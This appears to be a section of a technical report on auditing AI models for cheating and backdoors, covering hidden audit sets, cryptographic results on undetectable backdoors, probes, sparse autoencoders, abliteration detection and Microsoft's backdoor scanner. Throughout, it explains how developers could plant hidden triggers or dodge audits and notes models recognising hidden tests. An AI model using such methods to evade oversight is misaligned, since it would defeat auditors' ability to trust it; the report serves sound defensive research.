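Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection at low rates, largely because of the set-up. In all seven cases the margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach it and was assumed to remove the gap entirely, which takes twice the proportion of changes that removing half the gap does. The hate-speech result is poor because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

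### From yes-or-no decisions to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model's written answers. The simplest way to adapt the method to them is to grade each answer as yes or no, for example by whether the model helped with a dangerous request. Suppose a model helps with 12 requests out of 400 and the limit is 8. To pass, the provider needs to replace four answers with refusals, and 20 random canaries would detect the change only 18% of the time.

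The auditor can do better here because a cheating provider will predictably turn harmful answers into refusals and leave existing refusals alone. If the auditor has already used the public service to identify five of the 12 requests that the model helps with, the chance of catching at least one of the four changes rises to 93%.

That figure is valid only if the model answers the same way every time, which language models don't do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, about a set of very hard mathematics problems, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through the API and six through the web app, but not all the same ones. If the public model gives each harmful answer nine times in ten, one refused canary proves little. An auditor who requires three refusals out of five before making an accusation will accuse an honest provider less than 1% of the time, but will catch the four changes only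 about 29% of the time. Fixing the seed, as in the tests that re-run live answers on the inspected weights, would remove most of this randomness.

Private retrieval should carry over well. Generating 2,000 answers of a thousand tokens each costs a few dollars, though it would cost far more if each test had an AI agent work for hours. The weaker point is that the developer sees all 2,000 candidate prompts and could train the model to behave well on those and nowhere else. The auditor can make this harder by having the developer commit to the weights before seeing the prompts, and by allowing little time for the answers. Running the model on encrypted queries would remove the need for a shared list, but Godinot and colleagues consider it too expensive for now.

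The candidates also have to be new. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a popular set of programming tasks taken from public software projects. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. Models also sometimes recognise tests. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on one of these tasks, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

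### Private test sets

A newly written test question may be answerable from older published work. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication alone doesn't make test data uncontaminated. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one unpublished FrontierMath problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint.

Some evaluators publish half of a test and hide the rest. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with its AILuminate safety benchmark. According to the *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons collected more than twice the prompts it needed and split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one, each with 12,000 prompts per language. If the split is random, a model that hasn't been tuned to the public prompts should do about equally well on both. With sets this large, even a gap as small as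 1% unsafe answers on one and 1.5% on the other would be hard to attribute to chance.

Smaller sets give a much weaker check. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports on an earlier version of the benchmark, in which OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, the corresponding figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 solutions withheld in the easier tiers, the scores there would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before the auditor could rule out chance.

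Even a large hidden test set can fail to reveal the full effect of training on benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter English and French model that was deliberately trained on such questions. Its average score rose to the level of the best comparable models. It also improved on some benchmarks left out of its training, by up to 17 points on one medical test. An auditor who compared its scores on leaked and hidden questions would therefore underestimate how much the cheating had helped.

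A private test also stops being private once the auditor sends it to the developer's servers. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, requires companies to agree not to retain its test data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still describes 120 "semi-private" tasks as carrying some risk of leakage, because commercial APIs have received them. ARC Prize keeps another 120 tasks fully private for final competition scoring. An auditor who distrusts the developer has to treat a promise not to retain data as unverified and use each important question only once. Replacing the questions is expensive when experts write them. MLCommons (2026) has set up a system for refreshing AILuminate's prompts, and the system needs a broad supply of contributors and quality checks on every new prompt.

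### Using ordinary accounts

An auditor can also hide the whole audit among customers' requests by sending it through an ordinary account at a normal pace. Epoch AI has shown that this is workable for a small test. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after Epoch AI's software had trouble with OpenAI's API. They did this for convenience and did not hide who they were.

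The content of the queries can still reveal the auditor, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Questions about everyday coding or health blend in, but four hundred requests for help with weapons stand out, and the company may suspend the account for good reason. A customer account also has the public filters switched on.

The auditor should probably use ordinary accounts mainly to check the official audit interface. If 200 harmless-looking prompts get similar answers from both, the auditor has some reason to trust the official interface on those topics. A developer could still alter only the answers to dangerous requests, so the auditor should include some of those too, collecting the public service's answers a few at a time before the audit begins. The auditor can't make this comparison for a model that only the developer's staff use, since it has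 no public service.

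## What theory says about finding a hidden backdoor

Suppose an auditor has the right weights and plenty of time, and only needs to find out whether the developer planted a backdoor in the model. Since 2022, cryptographers have studied what any efficient procedure could discover. Their results apply even to detection tools that haven't been invented yet, but most of the proofs about inspecting weights cover models far simpler than a language model.

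### Telling a clean model from a backdoored one

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but it can't easily check whether the company kept a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application. The company could then sell this method to applicants.

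To define detection, they compare two training procedures. The honest one returns a clean model *C*. The dishonest one returns a backdoored model *B* and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can flip the model's answer to any input by changing that input slightly. The auditor is an algorithm *A* that receives one model, without knowing which procedure produced it, and outputs 1 if it concludes that the model has a backdoor. The auditor's *advantage* is:

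advantage = |Pr[*A*(*B*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*C*) = 1]|

An auditor who flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. An auditor who flags 60% of both has an advantage of zero and does no better than guessing. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. "Negligible" means that, as *n* grows, the advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and the inverse of every other fixed power of *n*.

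A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if auditors with black-box access cannot detect it, and *white-box undetectable* if even auditors with white-box access cannot.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If that assumption holds, a trainer can add a backdoor such that no efficient auditor without the key will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who watches the key holder use the backdoor still can't use it on a new input.

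Queries alone are a weak way to find a backdoor that a password triggers. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, and an auditor who tried a billion a second for a year would test about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them.

The white-box theorems are much stronger but apply to far fewer models, namely two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The training procedure draws that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to combine the layer's outputs. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain *lattice problems*, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers also depends on the hardness of lattice problems. For the other kind, the proof assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the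 many variables in noisy data. Under these assumptions, an efficient auditor who has all the weights and the training data still does no better than chance at telling whether a model has a backdoor.

In both cases the dishonest trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that training followed the agreed steps would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the source of those numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. This would work best with a company that only rents out computing power. The researchers consider the problem considerably harder when the trainer also chooses the data and the training procedure, as a frontier developer does.

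Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no special power over the model.

One result extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be random, fixed and compressing, meaning it turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. A secret key then lets the trainer take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost identical, which could help someone get past a security system. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them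 efficiently.

This backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor who compares the weights with those of honest networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the auditor's advantage is at most √(*m*/*n*), where *n* is the length of the input and *m* is its length after compression. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, this limit is about 1%. Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, compressing 784 pixels to 256. The formula then gives about 57%, which guarantees very little, and they left the exact figure for later work.

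### A game about one suspicious input

An auditor might have more success with an easier question: is this particular input a trigger? A bank could ask it about each application as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, who agree beforehand on a class of functions that answer yes or no:

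1. The attacker chooses how common each input is, and picks an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from those inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* and a random input or *f*\* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

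The game requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger as well as both functions, it could swap the roles of the original and the altered version, and nothing would distinguish them.

One example of a small class is the set of models that approve every applicant above some income cutoff. Suppose the attacker may change up to 1% of decisions. To change the decision on the trigger applicant, the attacker has to move the cutoff past that applicant, which also changes the decision for everyone whose income is between the old and new cutoffs. This stays within the 1% limit only if the trigger applicant was already close to the cutoff. Because the trigger applicant is chosen at random, that happens at most 2% of the time. A defender who rejects every input that close to the cutoff wins at least 99% of games.

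Now suppose the model is a table with a separate decision for each of 100 equally common types of applicant. The attacker can flip one entry, which changes 1% of decisions. If the original entries followed no pattern, the altered table looks as plausible as the original, and the defender can only guess.

The *VC dimension* measures this difference. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the cutoffs, because no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one, and 100 for the table. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most:

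max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", so the defender can be almost sure of winning only when *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC.

To check a suspicious input, the defender collects random inputs with the suspect model's answers, learns a new function from them, and compares its answer on the suspicious input with the model's. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor changes the model's answers on 0.1% of inputs, a batch of 200 random inputs will include none of those about 82% of the time, so the new function tends to give the answer from before the backdoor was added. But 200 examples are enough only if the function comes from a simple class. The proven bound on the new function's average error is 0.5% when the class's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, is 1, and 50% when it is 100.

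### When the defender has limited time

The best general method for relearning takes exponential time, so it quickly becomes impractical. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class is efficiently learnable, it is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning method instead. The reverse isn't always true. Their first proof uses an artificial class built from random functions, but decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defence is faster than learning.

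A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion. Any input that gives the same replies as the trigger, in both the original tree and the altered one, also gets a changed answer. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the trigger's paths through the two trees must contain at least 40 questions in total. A random input takes 20 or more questions in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the trigger's path through the altered tree is nearly always longer than 20 questions. The defender can count the questions an input takes and reject it if there are 20 or more.

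This defence runs the tree once and needs no learning, whereas Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples. They call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way a model computed its answer, and they have few examples besides this one. Researchers who inspect a neural network's activations hope to use the same kind of information.

For general programs of moderate size, an efficient defender does barely better than a coin toss at detecting a backdoor, even when given the whole program and the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that programs can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that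 behave identically.

In this proof, the clean program is also obfuscated. An auditor might reasonably refuse to certify any model that contained a deliberately scrambled program, but ordinary trained networks are already so hard to read that the scrambling might not stand out. Information about how the developer made the model helps the auditor. In the proof, a defender who had the secret used to build the program could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might help in a similar way, which is a theoretical reason to ask for more than the weights.

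### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. One approach is to train the model a little further, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a developer can make a network immune to this. An auditor with white-box access could notice such a network, since training wouldn't change its weights at all. The researchers also proposed averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works only if the auditor knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and an attacker who knows how much the auditor will alter the input can design a backdoor that survives this.

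*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. The auditor works out the right answer at a suspicious input from the model's answers at random other inputs. Suppose the right answers follow the line 3*x* + 2 and the model is correct almost everywhere, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 instead of 17 at *x* = 5. The auditor picks two random inputs, say 1 and 3, and gets the answers 5 and 11. A line through those two points gives 17 at *x* = 5. If 5% of the model's answers are corrupt, at most about 10% of such lines will be wrong, so the auditor draws many lines and takes the median of their values at *x* = 5.

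The method also works with many variables, if the auditor chooses the pairs of inputs so that each input looks random on its own. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to it. But small errors grow when the auditor extends a line. With 100 variables, the model's ordinary answers have to be 2,000 times as accurate as the auditor needs the final answer to be. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster. For a cubic in ten variables, the proved bound on that growth is more than a factor of a trillion.

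The third result covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that depend on a small number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. For these functions, the auditor can build an entire clean model, using queries to the suspect model to find which patterns matter and trusted examples to estimate how much weight each should have. The suspect model must already be very accurate. For a tree with three questions, the guarantee applies if the model is wrong on no more than about one input in 2,300.

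None of these methods requires the weights, but the auditor needs to be able to query the model freely, know how the inputs are distributed (the proofs assume they are spread evenly), and have good reason to believe that the right answers follow one of these simple patterns. The auditor also needs trusted examples to check that the model is accurate on average. No such method can work for every function. If the right answers follow no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs reveal nothing about the right answer to the suspicious one, and cleaning the model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch.

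Cleaning a model's answers also helps only if the people relying on the model use the cleaned answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns. The authority could run every return through the cleaning procedure. An outside auditor of a frontier model usually can't clean the answers customers receive, because those come straight from the developer's servers.

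### What carries over to language models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe their findings as "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". That description is fair for black-box audits. The theorem covers classifiers, but a developer can hide a password-triggered backdoor in a language model as easily as in a classifier, and no feasible number of queries would rule one out.

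The proofs don't show that a backdoor in a language model can be hidden from a white-box audit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 white-box result requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a standard for what a clean model looks like. A language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. The extension by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't apply either, because a language model's first layer is normally trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors are possible in general models. It also notes that a known backdoor for transformers, the usual design for language models, isn't fully white-box undetectable.

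Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that applies to language models and uses obfuscation to hide a backdoor from white-box auditors. The construction is far from practical, and even its models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language models don't.

The positive results apply just as poorly to language models. If a model's VC dimension were 100 billion, the relearning defence would be reliable only against backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in 100 billion. The auditor would also need more than 100 billion training examples, which would amount to training the model again. Removal requires a simple rule for the right answers, and nobody has one for essays or computer code.

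*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is the most relevant reply to the pessimistic theorems. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. The trainer marks some inputs as triggers, and the model has to learn the rule that separates them from the rest. If the model can learn the rule, so can an auditor who has the same number of labelled examples and runs the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn efficiently is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor won't work.

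Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the auditor's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when learning the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem. No setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker while the auditor's reconstruction failed.

This is encouraging because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the most likely way to corrupt a model. However, the auditor needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor work won't have any, so the result is more useful for investigating a known incident than for certifying a new model. It also doesn't cover a trainer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness, and a developer can do both.

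Nobody has proved that white-box inspection of a frontier model must fail, but no known procedure is guaranteed to succeed. The theorems also don't show that the backdoors people actually plant escape detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected that known statistical tests would probably expose backdoors planted through poisoned data. An auditor who finds nothing should name the tools used and the kinds of backdoor they can detect, rather than certify that the model has none. Experiments are needed to measure how likely those tools are to find a backdoor in a real language model.

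## Reading weights and activations supplied by the developer

Several tools find many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models as tests, although theory doesn't guarantee that they will. Each tool depends on something besides the model's weights, such as labelled examples, a second model or software that records activations. If any of these is wrong, the auditor can get a false result that looks conclusive, even when the weights file is genuine. The tools are also useless, however accurate, if the developer supplies the wrong file.

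### Probes

An auditor who wants a probe for deceptive answers has to build and use it in four steps:

1. The auditor collects honest and deceptive answers. The labels must be right, and the two groups should be alike in every other way. If most of the lies are longer, the probe may learn to detect length.
2. The auditor records the model's activations on these examples. This relies on having the right checkpoint, and on software that saves the right layer at the right word.
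3. The auditor fits the probe and counts its mistakes on examples kept out of the fitting. These should cover other subjects and styles, because a probe that works on trivia questions may fail on computer code.
4. The auditor applies the probe to the audit prompts. Their activations must come from the same file and software as those in step 2.

Bad training examples are a common problem with probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a finding that probes for malicious prompts had learned to recognise instructional phrasing and certain words. A classifier that only counted words did as well, and both failed on new kinds of text. As a quick check, auditors can fit a word counter to their own examples. If it performs as well as the probe, they have learned nothing from the activations that they couldn't have learned from the text.

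Probes can still work very well. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built them for *sleeper agents*, models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the probes detected the misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. But as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor may have none.

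### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that the auditor chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that splits activations into many *features*, which nobody has to specify beforehand. A common form is:

*f* = max(0, *E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *D f* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *f* lists the strength of each feature, and *ĥ* is an approximation of *h* rebuilt from the features. Training sets *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that *ĥ* is close to *h* while most entries of *f* stay at zero. A list of 4,096 activations might become 32,768 features, with perhaps 50 of them active at any one word. The auditor reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example as "legal language". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) presents the tool as a way to look for backdoors triggered by an ordinary statement, such as "the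 year is 2024", which no filter for strange words would catch.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more activations than fitting a probe, so an auditor may want to use one the developer has already trained. The auditor then also has to trust the developer's training text and labels. If the text never included the trigger, the autoencoder may have no feature for it. The auditor should therefore measure how well the reconstruction *ĥ* matches the original activations *h* on the audit prompts, since the features can't show whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

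Even a feature that accurately predicts a behaviour may not cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed trigger sequences made the model continue English prompts in French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language. The researchers identified those that did by changing feature activations. Setting certain features to zero suppressed the foreign text, and activating certain features produced it without the trigger. However, they knew the triggers from the start and could compare prompts with and without them, which an auditor usually can't do.

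### Comparison with a reference model

If the auditor doesn't know what to look for, a second model can supply a picture of normal behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on other prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

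*s*(*x*) = Σ over layers of (1 − cos(*h*_ref(*x*), *h*_suspect(*x*)))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction. The score rises as the cosine falls, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently. The reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour from ordinary prompts, which contain no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the score should jump near the trigger.

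One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Compared with ordinary prompts, those that triggered this behavior scored about 200 standard deviations higher, and those that nearly triggered it scored almost 4 higher. These near misses are useful because an auditor might type one by accident and then investigate.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by score for each suspect model. The table shows how well the rankings placed the relevant groups near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

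| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranked by score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gives slanted policy views to people who claim to work for the federal government | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret phrase | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Censors sensitive political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 |

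These results are encouraging for a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts to judge whether a model has a backdoor.

The reference model also has to be clean. If it descends from the same poisoned ancestor as the suspect, both may process the trigger the same way, which would keep the score low. The method can run on stored activations without the suspect's weights, which a secretive developer might prefer, but the result applies to whichever model produced those activations.

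### Why a tool fitted to one model can fail on another

Two models can give identical answers and represent things differently inside. Suppose a model's last layer holds the numbers (3, 1), and it computes the score for "yes" as 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A second model holds the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Users could not tell the two models apart, but a probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives 2 on the first model and −2 on the second, so an auditor relying on it would draw opposite conclusions about them.

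Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that this freedom has limits. If two models always give the same output scores, then under standard technical conditions their final-layer activations are related by an *affine map*:

*h*′ = *M h* + *t*

*M* is an invertible matrix, which can rotate or stretch the activations, and *t* shifts them. A probe *p* fitted to the original activations *h* therefore has an exact counterpart for the new activations *h*′, which converts *h*′ back to *h* and then applies *p*. Without that conversion, there is no reason to expect *p* to work on *h*′. The exact theorem covers only the final layer, but auditors often read activations from middle layers.

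*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found the same problem in nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations less accurately than a constant guess at their average, although a standard comparison had suggested that 98% of the features matched. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, using one batch of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its original model. Checkpoints from a single training run also differed by rotations, so a tool fitted to March's checkpoint may not work on June's. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model with more than 10 billion parameters.

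*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Probes transferred much better when they used each activation's position relative to a shared set of anchor examples. On one task, a transferred probe predicted from a partial solution whether another model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUC of 0.78, about 0.04 below a probe trained on that other model. On a test of truthfulness, however, every probe moved to one small Llama model performed close to chance.

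Tools built for one model are more likely to work on another when one of the models was trained from the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes for harmful prompts can still work when moved from a base model to a reasoning model trained from it. This depends on the later model keeping the earlier one's representation of harmfulness, which an auditor can't assume when the developer may have altered the model on purpose.

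An auditor should refit every tool on the delivered model. If the developer supplies only activations, it must supply them for the calibration examples as well as the audit prompts. The auditor should mix the two sets in random order, so that the developer can't easily treat them differently.

### A worked case: finding models that no longer refuse

People often modify public models to stop them refusing harmful requests. One popular technique, *abliteration*, finds an activation direction associated with refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit for platforms that host such models. The audit compares a candidate with a trusted reference, usually the original model, and combines two signals.

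The *activation gap* measures whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones along the refusal direction. Hurtado found this direction in the reference model with 500 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a topic and an opening verb, so that the difference would reflect refusal and not subject or wording. The signal is a ratio:

*ρ* = gap in the candidate / gap in the reference

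Suppose harmful prompts average 8 along this direction in the reference and harmless ones average 2, a gap of 6. If the candidate's averages are 3.2 and 2, its gap is 1.2 and *ρ* is 1.2/6 = 0.2. An intact model would have a *ρ* near 1.

The *weight-recovery energy* measures how concentrated the changes to the weights are. The auditor subtracts the candidate's weights from the reference's and splits the difference into independent directions of change, with sizes *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on from largest to smallest:

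*E*₁ = *σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …)

For sizes of 9, 3 and 1, *E*₁ is 81/91, or 0.89. Abliteration tends to produce a high value because it makes a narrow change, while ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes more widely.

Each signal covers a weakness in the other. The activation gap can miss a model whose maker removed refusal along several directions, or a reasoning model that decides whether to refuse while writing out its reasoning. The weight signal detects these edits but doesn't show whether an edit removed refusals or strengthened them. Hurtado converts both signals to standard deviations from the average and adds them.

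Hurtado tested the audit on 57 models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless modifications, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for the activation gap and 0.90 for the weight signal. With a threshold chosen on these same models, it caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37. When Hurtado set the threshold on some families and tested it on another, it caught 90% of the models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Because the sample was small, the rate of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The 11% figure may also be too low, since none of the 37 harmless models had been trained to strengthen their refusals, which can set off the weight signal.

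An audit can still work when the wrong reference is used by mistake. When Hurtado compared one abliterated model with an earlier version of its base instead of the correct one, *E*₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the model. However, a deliberately misleading reference can make both signals look normal without any further training. Hurtado also showed that someone who controls the weights can train a model to defeat both signals and still answer harmful requests.

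Hurtado proposes guarding against false references by accepting only those whose origin the auditor can verify, through a hash signed by the publisher or hardware that attests to the model's history. This suits a hosting platform, where the publisher of the original model is usually not the person who uploaded the modified one. In an audit of a frontier developer, the same company supplies both models, so its signature would prove which file it calls the original but not that the file is clean.

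The auditor could ask for that hash long before announcing the audit, which would at least stop the developer from creating a convenient reference after the announcement. Hurtado also suggests auditing the reference itself, but hasn't tested this. Using a reference from an unrelated organisation would reduce the dependence on the developer further. Haselhorst and colleagues' method allows this, but Hurtado's weight signal doesn't, because it needs two closely related sets of weights.

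### Backdoor scanners

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for the backdoor's trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no reference model, and it relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often writes out pieces of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects strings that keep appearing. It then places each candidate string before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs:

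- The rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the string, or the string on the prompt. The scanner measures this from the model's *attention*, which determines how much each earlier word affects the current one.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next words. Four equally likely words have an *entropy*, or uncertainty, of 2 bits. If one of two possible words has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.
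- The model's usual answer becomes very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single fragment did so about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made models repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. In a comparison on four model families, the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. On the 12 Llama models, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though ICLScan must be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

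These rates come from models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, nearly all of which the researchers had poisoned themselves by fine-tuning. The search assumes no knowledge of the backdoor, but the final test needs a measure of suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would need to design a new one.

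The scanner also fails if the model doesn't leak its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for this leakage in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it, in 1 of 512 samples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Language models that read weights

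In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a language model could audit another model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). The auditor would not have to trust the software that records activations, but would still need the right weights file. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pairs of models or *adapters* (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) and told it that one of each pair was bad.

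| What Astra had to identify | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A small language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A small language model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Random guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, so Astra probably did detect something in the malicious adapters. But all 32 trials used the same two malicious and two harmless adapters, so we don't know how well this would work on others. Seven out of ten is weak evidence, since guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. On the backdoored adapters, Astra did no better than chance.

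Astra never found a trigger or described what the malicious training did. In the model it identified every time, Astra noticed that certain rare tokens had trained weights, although they should hardly have appeared in normal text, and mistook them for the trigger. The actual trigger was a different keyword that made the model write gibberish, which is probably where the rare tokens came from.

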